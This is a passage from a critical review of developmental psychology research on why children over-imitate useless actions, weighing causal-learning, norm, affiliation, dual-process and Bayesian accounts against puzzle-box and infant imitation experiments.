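| Dome | 5.1 | No significant change | No significant change |

### How firmly the children held on

The covert test supports the hypothesis less well than the paper suggests. The Puzzle Box had produced by far the most copying, and its odds ratio fell from 147 to 6.9 once children thought the study was over. A child who believes that the bolt must come out before the door will open has no reason to leave it in because the experiment has ended. The Dome result was also close to a significant fall, with a p-value of about 0.07 from only 30 children. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really none, and researchers usually call anything below 0.05 significant.)

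Lyons, Young and Keil point out that the covert test was hard on the children's memory, because the children had seen the adult open each object only once and had since handled one or two others. This is a fair defence, and an experiment by Andrew Simpson and Kevin Riggs supports part of it. According to Speidel, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing imitation*, children in that experiment remembered fewer steps after a delay, and were more likely to forget the irrelevant step than the useful one. Children can probably work out the useful step again by looking at the box, since the door is obviously a way in. But if a child looks at the box and works out a method without the bolt, her idea of the box has not changed very deeply.

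Habit may also explain the copying that remained. The children had just got the turtles out with the useless steps included, so some may have repeated a method that had worked. But the adult students tested by McGuigan and colleagues almost completely dropped the useless steps in a similar covert test. The comparison is rough, because the students had also seen the short way, but it suggests the children were less sure than the adults that the steps were useless.

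The warning is better evidence because the experimenter directly asked children to do what they could not do if the hypothesis were right. But about 15 warned children tried each object, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate fall in copying. Also, "only do the things you have to do" can refer to rules as well as mechanisms. For example, a child has to take off her shoes at a swimming pool because of a rule. The training reduced this ambiguity by tying "have to" to what makes the dinosaur come out, but a three-year-old may not have applied that meaning to a new object.

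A more general doubt is whether the objects were easy to understand. Children who saw no demonstration mostly left the useless parts alone, but those parts were some way from the turtle, so a child reaching for it would not touch them whether or not she knew what they did. If children were unsure about the bolt, copying the adult was sensible, and the demonstration need not have overridden what they could see. Psychologists have since worked out this possibility in terms of probabilities.

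### The igloo

Children might also keep copying despite every attempt to stop them simply because they love to copy. Lyons, Young and Keil therefore looked for a case in which their hypothesis predicts that copying will stop. They used the contact principle, the rule that one mechanical object cannot affect another without touching it. Even three-month-old babies react with surprise when one object seems to move another from a distance. If children copy the adult's actions because they register them as causes, they should stop when the actions could only work at a distance, while children who copy for fun or out of curiosity should continue.

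The test object, the Igloo, had two halves joined by a removable piece. The adult did something useless to one half and then got the turtle out of the other. One group of children saw this with the halves joined, and the other saw the same actions with the halves apart. The 29 children were the same ones as in the warning experiment, and they always saw the Igloo first so that the warning could not affect the result.

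Children copied the useless action much more often when the halves were joined (odds ratio 5.3, p = 0.04). When the halves were apart, they did not perform it significantly more often than children who had seen no demonstration. If the same pattern holds in the running example, a child who copies a tap on the lid would not copy a tap on the table beside the box.

Lyons, Young and Keil conclude that over-imitation comes from causal reasoning, not from an indiscriminate wish to copy. Their argument is well constructed, because the causal explanation predicted the result in advance and the rival explanations predicted something different. But the experiment is small for a conclusion that depends on it so heavily. The published figures fit two possible splits. Either 12 of 15 children copied when the halves were joined and 6 of 14 when they were apart, or 8 of 14 copied when they were joined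 and 3 of 15 when they were apart. In both cases, the p-value would have been above 0.05 if one fewer child had copied in the joined group. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives a p-value of about 0.06. The true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1, which would mean no effect, to nearly 28.

If a larger experiment found the same thing, it would rule out the idea that children copy everything an adult does, but not the idea that they copy everything done to the toy they are playing with. Separating the halves turns one toy into two, so a child who thinks "this is how we play with the igloo" may no longer count an action on the other half as part of the game. A child who takes the steps to be a rule for opening the igloo could reason the same way. To distinguish these explanations from mistaken causal learning, an experimenter would need two parts that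 plainly belong together but can't affect each other.

The contact principle also allows a lot of copying. Children kept using the useless top hole of Horner and Whiten's clear box, which is consistent with the causal hypothesis because the rod touched the box and a child might imagine some connection through its walls. So contact with any part of the same object seems to be enough for a child to treat an action as a possible cause.

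The hypothesis must also explain why the children respected the contact principle but not the efficiency principle. Even babies expect people to act efficiently, yet in every experiment the children copied the adult's useless steps. Lyons, Young and Keil reply that an inefficient action can still be a cause, while an action with no contact looks causally impossible. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis depend on a judgement about which kinds of visible evidence a child will let the adult's behaviour override.

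### Copying at a cost, and copying accidents

Lyons, Damrosch and colleagues (2011), in *The scope and limits of overimitation in the transmission of artefact culture*, tested the hypothesis with three more experiments. Children copied useless steps even in a competition where the extra time could make them lose. But their copying depended on whether the adult acted on purpose.

The competition result fits well with the idea that children copy because of a false belief about cause and effect. A runner who thinks she has to touch every post on the course will touch them all, however badly she wants to win. The result fits less well with the idea that children copy to share a pleasant activity with the adult, since a race gives them something else to care about. But a child may instead believe that touching the posts is a rule of the race, and she would then lose time in the same way without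 being mistaken about what the posts do.

The result about intention shows that children don't copy every movement that comes before the prize. Lyons and colleagues think a mechanism for learning about objects should work this way, because an adult who accidentally knocks a lever with her elbow reveals nothing about whether the lever matters. The result is also expected if children are learning rules, since nobody takes an accident to be the correct way to do something. If children had copied accidents as readily as deliberate steps, it would have been a serious problem for the causal hypothesis, so the hypothesis passed a real test, but the result doesn't favour it over its main rival, rule learning.

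### What would count against the hypothesis

If children's false beliefs are "the true cause of overimitation", as the hypothesis holds, children should not often copy steps that they know to be useless. Children can learn that steps are useless by seeing the object work without them. Speidel and colleagues describe an experiment by Stefanie Hoehl and others in which children copied an inefficient demonstrator, then dropped the useless steps after seeing someone open the same box the short way. This result fits the causal hypothesis if children can correct a false belief when they see evidence against it. In the running example, the tenth demonstration should then greatly reduce a child's tapping.

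Children who learn the short way before they see the long one provide a harder test of the causal explanation, because they have already opened the box themselves without the extra steps. The results conflict. In a 2018 experiment by Hanna Schleihauf and others, children who had seen the short way first did not take up the useless steps afterwards. But in a later experiment by Schleihauf's group, five- and six-year-olds switched from the long way to the short way and then back again when the last demonstration included the useless steps. Preschoolers tested by Speidel and colleagues also added useless steps to a method that already worked. These children probably had some reason to copy other than believing the steps were necessary, although they could conceivably have thought that the experimenter had locked the box in the meantime.

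The hypothesis concerns objects whose workings a child has yet to learn, so children should copy little when the objects are familiar. Marin and colleagues report considerable evidence that letting children explore an apparatus, or become familiar with it, does not eliminate over-imitation. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* used objects that five- to eight-year-olds already knew, and 62 percent of the children copied a useless step at least once during the session, which is a lenient measure. Because all of the objects were familiar, the study can't show whether unfamiliar ones would have produced more copying. Still, a false belief about how a familiar container works is unlikely to explain why so many children copied.

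The evidence on age is mixed. Lyons, Young and Keil predicted that over-imitation would increase between infancy and early childhood, as children come to rely more on other people's actions to learn about causes. Consistent with this, Nicola McGuigan and others found in 2007 that five-year-olds over-imitated while three-year-olds were more likely to copy only the useful steps. However, the children in the study of familiar objects also copied more between the ages of five and eight. Children learn a great deal about boxes and lids over those years, so if ignorance were the cause, they should copy less. High rates of copying among the adults at Edinburgh Zoo raise the same difficulty, although *Social Learning in the Real-World* points out that an automatic process would produce copying on that scale if it lasted into adulthood.

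Children's beliefs about how a box works should also not depend on where the experimenter is looking. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2019) had 86 children aged 4 to 11 watch an adult open boxes with some unnecessary actions. The experimenter then watched the child, turned away or left the room. Children copied more when she watched or left than when she turned away. The box had not changed, so at least some of the copying must have come from how the children saw their relationship with the experimenter. A simple wish to please an observer cannot explain this, because the children should then have copied least when she was out of the room.

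The experiments may encourage this kind of copying. Evans (2018) notes that the demonstrations usually resemble teaching, and that multiple demonstrators usually agree. Children might conclude that the experimenter expects the useless step, or that they ought to do it, without having any view about what it does. The 2007 training was meant to remove this expectation, but the children may still have held it. Several groups of psychologists have now used a more direct test, which is to ask children whether the step is necessary. Children who copy a step and then call it unnecessary do not have the false belief that the hypothesis attributes to them.

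## Copying as learning rules and joining in

When researchers have asked children about the useless step, few have said that it helps to get the prize out. Many perform it anyway, and psychologists have proposed two main reasons why a child might copy a step she knows has no effect. On the norm account, she thinks the step is part of how the task should be done. On the affiliation account, she copies it because she wants to be like the demonstrator or wants the demonstrator to like her.

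Football illustrates the norm account. A striker who carried the ball over the goal line in her hands would get it there more reliably than one who kicked it, but she would not be playing football. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) argue in *Why do children overimitate?* that children can see an adult's odd way of opening a box in the same light. On this view, tapping the box and opening its door make up one activity, and a person who only opens the door has left out half of it. If the child is right about the activity, the tap isn't superfluous, and Keupp and her colleagues think "over-imitation" is the wrong word for copying it.

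On the affiliation account, the child sees the tap and the opening as separate and adds the tap for the adult's sake. She has no particular reason to care whether anyone else taps, as she would if she had learned a rule. Much of the evidence depends on this difference.

### What children say about the step

In 2011, Kenward, Karlsson and Persson asked preschool children, before their turn with an object, what they were going to do with it and why. According to Hoehl and colleagues, most children said they would perform both the necessary and the unnecessary action. They could explain what the necessary action was for, but many said they did not know why they would perform the unnecessary one. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* reports that only 10 percent of the five-year-olds gave a causal reason for the unnecessary action.

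This is awkward for automatic causal encoding. A child who thinks that the tap opens the door ought to be able to say so, since she can say what the useful action does. But the interviews are weaker evidence that children are following a rule. "I don't know" is not the same as "because you're supposed to", and a child might say "I don't know" because she assumes the step does something but hasn't worked out what. Kenward and his co-authors also accepted that children may act on beliefs they cannot put into words. They analysed only the children who performed the unnecessary action, so the interviews can't show whether children who left it out thought about it differently.

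### Correcting a puppet

Kenward then used a measure that does not rely on children's explanations. *Over-imitating preschoolers believe unnecessary actions are normative* (2012) reported that preschoolers criticised a third party who left out the unnecessary action. People object when somebody breaks a rule, but not usually when somebody declines to be friendly in the way they are.

Keupp and colleagues ran a fuller experiment on this idea with 48 three-year-olds and 47 five-year-olds. Each child played three games, each with a main apparatus that produced an effect, such as ringing a bell, and a separate part that did not touch the apparatus. The adult always performed the useless action on the separate part.

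All the children saw the adult perform the whole sequence twice, but she introduced it differently to two groups. To draw one group's attention to the method, she first showed the child what the apparatus could do, then said she would show what else one could do, and gave the game a made-up name such as "daxing". For the other group, she drew attention to the goal by calling the same sequence something like "ringing the bells". After the child's turn, a puppet played the game twice, once with the useless action and once without. After each of the puppet's turns, the adult asked the child whether the puppet had done it correctly.

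Children in both groups often copied the useless action. They protested only when the puppet left it out, and protested more if the adult had stressed the method. Children in the method group also called the omission a mistake when the adult asked.

Protest alone doesn't show whether a child has learned a rule or holds a mistaken causal belief, as Keupp and colleagues point out. A child who thinks the useless action makes the bell ring will also object when the puppet skips it, just as she would tell someone that they had forgotten to plug in the lamp. The difference should appear only after the bell has rung, when a child with the false belief has seen that the action was unnecessary and has no reason left to object, while a child who has learned a rule still thinks the puppet did it wrong. The adult's question after each turn therefore tests whether children object even after the puppet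 has succeeded.

The comparison between the groups also counts against mistaken causal learning as an explanation. The adult had shown the method group what the apparatus did before she introduced the useless action, so these children had less reason to think that the action caused the effect, yet they protested more.

The experiment has weaknesses. In a warm-up, the puppet made mistakes, such as pushing a puzzle piece into the wrong slot, to encourage the children to step in, so they had just practised correcting it. Much of the result also depends on the use of a made-up name. If an adult says that "daxing" is a sequence of actions, then a puppet that skips one hasn't daxed, and a child can know this without thinking that anyone ought to dax. In most puzzle-box studies the adult gives no such name. Finally, the children who heard about the goal copied often but protested less. Some of them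 presumably had another reason for copying, so the experiment does not show that rules account for over-imitation in general.

Children also weigh these rules against others. Hoehl and colleagues report that in a 2016 experiment by Stefanie Keupp and others, the useless action sometimes destroyed or used up something the experimenter valued. Children copied the action less in those cases, whether the adult had presented the sequence as a convention or as a means to an end, and they changed what they criticised the puppet for. A child who automatically registered the action as a cause should have kept performing it. So should a child who wanted above all to match the adult, unless she thought the adult would mind losing the object.

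### How children recognise a ritual

If children learn rules from demonstrations, they need to tell rules from techniques. Psychologists who study ritual suggest that people interpret actions in two ways. In the instrumental stance, they look for a physical reason for the action, and in the ritual stance, they look for a custom behind it. Repetition, redundancy, several people doing the same thing in the same way, and the lack of any possible physical reason all make the ritual stance more likely.

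Rachel Watson-Jones and others tested one of these cues by changing only how a sequence ended. Preschoolers copied the sequence more faithfully when the objects finished exactly where they had started than when it produced a visible change. Mark Nielsen and others found that children copied useless actions at high rates even when the adult performed them after reaching the goal, or when there was no goal. It's hard to see what effect a child could mistakenly attribute to these actions. A wish to learn rules or join in may also explain why preschoolers gave up stickers to copy actions that looked like a ritual but not to copy others.

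*The role of context in "overimitation"* offers a simpler explanation of the same findings. Repeated and inefficient movements look as if they are made for their own sake, as in a dance, so the child takes the movement itself to be the goal. She would then copy the tap without thinking that anyone ought to tap. The protests favour the norm account over this explanation, but only in the experiments that recorded them.

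### Copying to be like someone

Harriet Over and Malinda Carpenter have made the main case that children over-imitate to affiliate with others. In a 2009 experiment, they showed some children a scene in which a group left somebody out and showed others a similar scene without the exclusion. The children who had seen the exclusion then imitated an adult more closely. Over and Carpenter suggest that a reminder of exclusion makes children want to belong, and that copying is one way to do so. This is less direct evidence about over-imitation than it sounds, because their measure of copying combined over-imitation (whether the child performed the useless action) with the child's choice of tool and how often the child performed the useful action.

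In a later review, Over and Carpenter argued that what children copy depends on their goal. A child who wants to learn how an object works copies selectively. A child who wants to get on with the demonstrator, or to find out how people in her group behave, copies everything. The last of these explanations is close to the norm account.

The best evidence that children's copying depends on who is with them comes from a 2011 experiment by Mark Nielsen and Cornelia Blank. Children watched two adults open a box, one with useless actions and one without. One adult then left, and the other handed the box to the child. Children performed the useless actions if the adult who had performed them stayed, and left them out if the other adult stayed. All the children had seen both demonstrations, so they had the same evidence about the box. A rule about how to open it also shouldn't depend on which adult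 is in the room, unless children think of it as that adult's own rule.

In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, 94 children each did five simple tasks with familiar objects. In one, a demonstrator undid the clips on a box, tapped the lid twice, took it off and lifted out a toy duck. In another, she turned a block all the way round before adding it to a tower. The researchers told each child to finish the task as quickly as possible, but 62 percent still copied the unnecessary actions.

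Children who watched the demonstrator in person copied 2.9 of the five useless steps on average, while those who watched her on video copied 1.2. On the duck box, the in-person group copied the tap 70 percent of the time and the video group 31 percent. This fits the affiliation account, since children have little reason to try to befriend someone in a recording. Very young children learn less from screens than from people, but the researchers argue that this gap mostly disappears by about age three.

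When the demonstrator made eye contact just before a useless step, older children copied the step less often, and younger children copied it about as often as they did without eye contact. Based on the affiliation account, the researchers had expected more copying, because people mimic one another's movements more after eye contact. One explanation the researchers offer is that the look made the older children think about the step and notice that it was pointless.

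### Calling it silly and doing it anyway

After the five tasks, each child in this study saw ten short excerpts of the demonstrations, five with a useful action and five with a useless one. The child rated each action on a five-point scale, with a smartly dressed man at the sensible end and a clown at the silly end. For each task, the researchers subtracted the rating of the useful action from the rating of the useless one.

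On average, children rated the useless action as sillier by 1.4 to 2.2 points, depending on the task. They also rated the steps they had copied as slightly sillier than the steps they had left out. If copying came from a false causal belief, they should have thought the copied steps were fairly sensible.

The evidence that children copied sillier steps more often is weak. The p-value was 0.05, and the analysis treated each child's five attempts as independent, which they probably were not. This tends to make a p-value smaller than it should be. A second analysis in the paper implies that each extra point of silliness raised the odds of copying by about 15 percent, which is a small effect. It is safer to conclude that thinking a step silly did not stop children from copying it than that they copied it because it was silly.

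Even that depends on what the children meant by "silly". They saw each action on its own, and tapping a lid looks odd outside the full sequence. A child may also think an action is silly and still think it works. The ratings would be better evidence if the researchers had asked whether the duck would come out without the tap. The ratings also can't distinguish between the two social accounts, because a child who knows the step does nothing could copy it either to follow a rule or to please the demonstrator.

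### When sight and social cues disagree

Burdett, McGuigan and colleagues (2018), in *The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping 'over-imitation'*, compared the effects of what children could see and what they knew about the demonstrators. They tested 165 children aged four to seven at Edinburgh Zoo, with clear and opaque boxes like those Horner and Whiten had used. Two adults, who appeared to be zoo visitors, each showed the child how they thought the prize came out. One did the useless steps at the top hole before going to the front door, and the other went straight to the door. Neither took out the prize, and both left before the child's turn.

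For some children, the experimenter first taught one adult how to open the box, behind a screen low enough for the child to see the lesson but not the box. The taught adult was always the one who then used the longer method. The table gives the results for the six- and seven-year-olds. The score is the number of useless actions they performed, up to six.

| Box | Had one adult received a lesson? | Children who used a useless action | Average score |
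|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | No | 20% | 0.5 |
| Clear | Yes | 26% | 1.1 |
| Opaque | No | 50% | 2.3 |
| Opaque | Yes | 74% | 3.2 |

The children copied significantly more on the opaque box than on the clear one, with or without the lesson. The lesson raised the score on both boxes, but neither increase was statistically significant, with about 20 children in each group. A clear majority followed the longer method only when the box was opaque and they had been given the lesson. The four- and five-year-olds showed no such pattern.

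Burdett and her co-authors treat the lesson as social information, but it also tells the child something about the box. Somebody who has just had a lesson probably knows how the box works, so a child who cared only about the prize would have good reason to follow her when the inside was hidden. The older children's behaviour therefore looks like a sensible judgement about whom to believe, and isn't strong evidence that they were learning a rule or trying to make a friend.

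Clay and Tennie, in *Is over-imitation a uniquely human phenomenon?*, gave children hardly any physical reason to copy a demonstrator's gestures. The demonstrator looked at a small wooden box, made two gestures and then opened the box to reveal a reward. In one version, she rubbed the lid with the back of her hand, then rotated her wrist in the air beside the box. In the other, she traced a cross on the lid, then traced round the groove. In the first version, 21 of 27 children copied at least one gesture, as did 21 of 26 in the second. None of the 19 children who had not seen the gestures made any of them.

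Of the 13 children in that version who copied only one gesture, 10 copied the wrist turn, even though it never touched the box. Clay and Tennie attribute this to memory, since the children had seen that gesture last. The igloo experiment would lead one to expect children to ignore a gesture that made no contact, but evidently they don't always do so. Hoehl and colleagues think social pressure explains the difference, because the children with the igloo were alone and the experimenter had told them to leave out anything silly, while Clay and Tennie's demonstrator stayed.

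Some children may also have copied the gesture because they thought it might help open the box. Clay and Tennie swapped the box for a replica that would not open, so that participants would keep trying. A child who has pulled at a stuck lid may well try the hand movement, as an adult presses a lift button again.

Several other experiments suggest that children's feelings about the demonstrator matter less than the affiliation account implies. In an experiment that Stefanie Hoehl and others published in 2014, five-year-olds copied a stranger who never spoke to them or looked at them about as often as they copied a friendly adult. Friendliness made a difference only later, when a second adult opened the box the short way. If she was friendly, children dropped the useless actions, but children she ignored tended to keep them.

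Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz (2025), in *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*, expected children to copy a useless action more if they saw two people perform it together, since joint action looks more like a custom. They tested 101 children aged three to six in Vienna and Budapest and found similar rates of copying after joint and individual demonstrations. The box used in the demonstrations was opaque, so the children may have copied to find out how it worked, which would have hidden a social effect.

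### Two processes

Neither social account explains why children are more willing to copy a useless push on a button than a clap of the hands, and mistaken beliefs about a box do not explain why they change their behaviour depending on who is in the room. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, Hanna Schleihauf and Stefanie Hoehl propose and test the idea that children copy in two ways.

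The first process is quick and takes little thought. When an adult does something to the box that looks like an ordinary, effective action, such as pushing a lever, the child copies it without asking what it is for. Under automatic causal encoding, she has a false belief about the lever, whereas Schleihauf and Hoehl's account requires only that she has not considered what it is for. The second process is slower and starts when something makes the child think, such as an action that obviously cannot work or a second person getting the prize without the extra steps. She then decides whether to copy, depending on whether she cares more about the prize, the rule or the person.

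If the first process ignores the demonstrator's character, children should copy even someone they dislike, until they learn there is a shorter way. Schleihauf and Hoehl tested this with 89 children of about five. Each child coloured pictures with three experimenters. One experimenter tore up another's picture and threw it in the bin, and the third comforted the victim and gave her a new picture to colour.

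One of the two experimenters then showed the child how to get a golden marble out of a clear box with a magnetic rod. She added four useless steps: clapping, pushing a lever on top of the box, tapping the rod in her palm and pressing a button on the side. The child then had a turn alone. Next, the other experimenter got a marble out using only the rod, and the child had a second turn alone. A comparison group of 28 children saw no demonstration.

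| | Average number of useless steps, first turn | Average after seeing the short way |
|---|---|---|
| Helper showed the long way | 2.14 | 1.21 |
| Picture-tearer showed the long way | 1.61 | 0.97 |
| No demonstration | 0.60 | – |

Children did copy the demonstrator who tore the picture, but they copied less after seeing the shorter method. They were also much more likely to copy the steps that touched the box than the clapping and palm-tapping. This is roughly what the two-process account predicts.

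The decisive prediction was that children would become more loyal to the helper than to the picture-tearer after seeing the short way, but the analysis found no significant sign of this. Schleihauf and Hoehl instead compared each group with the children who had seen no demonstration, and only the helper's group still performed significantly more useless steps. But the two groups' averages, 1.21 and 0.97, are close, and one average can fall just above a statistical threshold and the other just below it without the two differing reliably from each other.

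The claim that children at first copy regardless of who is demonstrating also depends on there being no difference, which a small study cannot establish. On the first turn, the children copied about a third more steps from the helper than from the picture-tearer. With about 30 children in each group, that gap could easily be chance, but it could also be real. The lever was a poor test too, since half of the children who had seen no demonstration pushed it. The button was a much better test, since only 3 of those 28 children pressed it, compared with 45 of the 61 who had seen someone press it.

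### What each account adds

Mistaken causal learning is the best explanation of why children, when left alone, prefer to copy actions on the object that holds the prize. A wish to please or to follow rules would not obviously produce that preference. But the hypothesis does not explain well why children copy the extra steps after seeing the box work without them. It also requires children to hold false beliefs that most of them do not report. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* suggests that the hypothesis may apply mainly to the youngest children, because the studies that best support it tested children under six.

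Only the norm account explains why children tell a puppet that it made a mistake after it has rung the bell. Hoehl and colleagues note that the affiliation account could explain these corrections only if the child believed that the demonstrator wanted everybody to do it her way, and felt responsible for making sure they did. Such a child has, in effect, learned a norm. The norm account also explains why a new name, or an ending that leaves everything as it was, changes how closely children copy the same movements.

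The affiliation account explains why children copy whichever adult has stayed in the room. It doesn't easily explain why most of the visitors to Edinburgh Zoo copied a stranger who had already walked away, or why children copied somebody they had just seen tear up a picture. Affiliation probably makes children copy more or for longer, but in most cases doesn't start the copying.

The two-process account fits more of these findings than the other accounts do, partly because it incorporates them. This breadth makes it hard to refute, since a researcher can attribute unselective copying to the quick process and selective copying to the slow one. It would be easier to test with an independent measure of which process was at work, such as how long a child hesitates before acting. Its most useful contribution is the idea that a child may copy a step without thinking on her first try and for a reason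 on her second.

The accounts predict different reactions to the tenth demonstration, in which the door opens without a tap. A child who thought the tap worked should become less inclined to tap. A child who had learned a rule should think the demonstrator forgot something, and might say so. A child who wanted to be like the demonstrator would probably keep tapping, since the demonstrator usually does, especially if the demonstrator stayed to watch.

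## Copying as a reasonable bet under uncertainty

A child who copies an adult's tap on a box may be unsure what the tap does, and copy it because leaving out a step that matters would be worse than adding one that doesn't. Most explanations of over-imitation instead give her a settled reason: she thinks the tap works, or that it is a rule, or that it will please the adult. Psychologists have modelled the child's uncertainty with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The child starts with a rough sense of how likely a tap is to matter, called a prior. She sees the adult tap, considers how likely the adult would be to do that if the tap were useless, and ends up with a revised probability, called the posterior. The claim is that her choices roughly match the results of this calculation, not that she does the calculation herself.

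### What the tap is worth

Suppose an observer gets one attempt at the box in the running example. If she taps and then opens the door, she scores 8 whether or not the tap is necessary. If she tries the door without tapping, she scores 9 if the tap is unnecessary and −1 if it is necessary, because the step loses her a point and the door stays shut. If q is the probability that the tap is necessary, skipping it scores 9 − 10q on average, which is less than 8 when q is above 0.1. So she should copy the tap if she thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is necessary, even if she thinks it is probably useless.

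Suppose a child watches an adult tap an opaque box, and her prior probability that the tap is necessary is 0.2. The adult knows the box well, and so always taps if the tap is necessary and only one time in ten if it isn't. After one demonstration, the probability that the tap is necessary is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 0.71. If the box is clear and she can see that the tap touches nothing important, her prior might be only 0.01, and the same calculation gives 0.09.

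| Prior chance that the tap is necessary | Chance after one demonstration | Average score for opening alone | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 1.9 | Copy the tap (8) |
| 0.02 | 0.17 | 7.3 | Copy the tap (8) |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 8.1 | Open alone |

The break-even prior probability that the tap matters is about 0.011, so a child looking into a clear box who is 98 percent sure that the tap does nothing should still copy it. A small doubt about what she can see is enough to justify copying, even without the false belief proposed in the automatic causal encoding account.

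The result depends heavily on how often knowledgeable adults do useless things. If they add a useless tap half the time, a prior of 0.02 that the tap matters rises only to 0.04, and the child should leave it out. So children should copy less from an adult who has often taken pointless steps before. Lyons, Young and Keil warned children about silly extra steps. On the figures above, those children should have stopped copying unless they had started with more than about one chance in twenty that the step mattered, but the warning made no significant difference.

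### What preschoolers infer from several demonstrations

Puzzle boxes are a poor test of the Bayesian account because nobody knows how likely a child thinks it is, before any demonstration, that a bolt matters. In *Children's Imitation of Causal Action Sequences*, Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011) avoided this problem by controlling the evidence and using unfamiliar toys, a rubbery ball and a stuffed toy with rings and tabs. An experimenter could do six things to each toy, such as knocking, rolling or squishing it. She told the child that the toy played music but that she didn't know how to make it go. She then tried five sequences of three actions, showing each twice. The researchers triggered the music by remote control.

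The 81 children, aged about four and a half on average, formed three groups of 27 that saw different patterns of success. The table shows these patterns, using a letter for each action. Its last row shows a later group of 27, who saw the same evidence as the BC group from an experimenter who presented herself as a teacher.

| Group | Music played after | No music after | All three actions | Last two only | Last one only | Something else |
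|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | ABC (three times) | DEC, EDC | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| BC | ABC, DBC, EBC | ADC, AEC | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| C | ABC, ADC, DBC, AEC, EBC | None | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| BC, taught | ABC, DBC, EBC | ADC, AEC | 14 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

In the BC group, the first action varied, but B followed by C occurred every time the music played. Seven of those children did only B and C, although nobody had shown them that pair by itself. If children automatically assumed that every action in a successful sequence was necessary, they should have done all three. In the C group, where any sequence ending in C worked, eight children did only C.

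Buchsbaum and colleagues compared the children with a Bayesian model. For each sequence the model considers the whole and its endings as possible causes, so ABC yields ABC, BC and C. It starts from two expectations, which are that an effect usually has few causes and that adults rarely waste actions. The prior chance that a sequence of n actions is a cause is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) × e^(−β(n − 2)))

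where a low p favours few causes and a high β favours long ones. The values that best fitted the children were p = 0.1 and β = 1.4. They give a three-action sequence a prior of 0.31, a two-action sequence 0.10 and a single action 0.03. The model then drops every combination of causes that conflicts with what happened, and assumes that children choose each sequence about as often as it is likely to be the right one.

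For the ABC group, the failures rule out C alone as the cause. The fitted formula predicts that 78 percent of children will choose ABC and 22 percent BC, and the children chose ABC over BC by 20 to 1. For the BC group, it predicts an about even split, and the children chose ABC over BC by 10 to 7. BC explains all three successes with one cause, while the longer sequences need three, but the expectation that adults don't waste actions favors the longer sequences. Across the three groups, the correlation between the model's predictions and the children's choices was 0.93.

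The teacher changed only the framing. She said, "I'm going to show you how it works," and treated each outcome as expected. A helpful teacher who knew that B and C were enough would presumably have shown just those two. She kept doing three things, which suggests that all three matter, so the model predicts more copying of the whole sequence. None of the taught children did B and C alone.

The disappearance of the short version is the best-supported part of this result. The number of children who copied all three actions rose only from 10 to 14, and almost half of the taught group did something else. Buchsbaum and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between the model's predictions and the children's choices, without refitting the model. But this correlation covers only four proportions, and two of them came from the BC group, whose choices had already helped to fit the model. Since each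 child gave one response, it is also unclear whether each child weighed the possibilities or different children settled on different answers.

Because the toys had no visible workings, copying the whole sequence isn't strictly over-imitation. But Buchsbaum and colleagues suggest that teacher-like demonstrations in the earlier puzzle-box studies may also have led children to copy the whole sequence.

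### Infants and the head touch

A well-known experiment seems to show much younger children weighing an adult's reasons. In 2002, György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király showed 14-month-olds a woman who lit a lamp by touching it with her forehead. For some infants, she wore a blanket loosely round her shoulders and rested her free hands on the table. For others, she pretended to be cold and held the blanket closed with both hands. A week later, 69 percent of the infants who had seen her hands free touched the lamp with their own heads, compared with 21 percent of the others.

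This fits the idea that copying is a reasonable bet. A woman whose hands are full would use her head whether or not the head mattered, so her doing so is little evidence that it does. A woman with free hands who uses her head anyway probably has a reason. In the running example, the same difference holds between an adult who taps the box on purpose and one who has to lean on it to keep her balance.

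Király, Csibra and Gergely, two of whom worked on the original study, later called this explanation "un-falsifiable" in *Beyond rational imitation*, because it counted as rational both the infants who copied and those who didn't. They also pointed out that every infant in the 2002 study had used a hand too, so all of them knew an easier way. In their own experiment, with 69 infants, the gap between free and occupied hands appeared when the adult looked at the infant and called her name. It did not appear when the adult ignored the infant and did the same thing at a table about two metres away. They conclude that infants take being addressed as a sign that something worth learning will follow, much as Buchsbaum's preschoolers did with the teacher. The infants learned "use your head" rather than a particular movement. Only 3 of the 28 who copied touched the lamp with their foreheads, and the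 rest used a mouth, nose or cheek or just leaned in close.

Other researchers think the gap has nothing to do with infants' reasoning. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that the odd sight of a woman wrapped to the neck in a blanket distracted infants from what she did with her head. They first replicated the original result, with 10 of 14 infants copying her when her hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were occupied. When the woman also wore the blanket, hands occupied, during five minutes of play before the demonstration, 11 of 15 infants copied her. If infants were reasoning about her hands, the extra time should have made the constraint clearer and copying rarer. The researchers also tried to distract infants in the free-hands version by putting two red smiley faces on the table, but copying fell only to 8 of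 15, which was not a significant drop.

Markus Paulus and others proposed that infants copy movements that match what their own bodies can do. An infant who leans down to a lamp has to put her hands on the table, as the woman with free hands did. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) describes Paulus's strongest condition, in which the woman rested her hands on two balls on the table. Infants copied her readily even though her hands were occupied. *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* (Buttelmann and Zmyj, 2012) defends the original explanation against some of Paulus's other conditions. In one of these, a button held the blanket closed, leaving the woman's hands free but hidden, and infants rarely copied her. They may not have known what a button does and thought she was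 holding the blanket. But Paulus's proposal can't explain why Beisert's infants copied a woman they had grown used to seeing in a blanket.

Heimann and colleagues did not find the gap. In two studies with 63 infants, 46.2 percent copied when the hands were visible and 45.9 percent when the blanket covered them. With this many infants, that result makes a true gap as wide as the original 48 points very unlikely under their conditions. But their adult never shivered or said that she was cold, so the infants had fewer clues to why her hands were unavailable.

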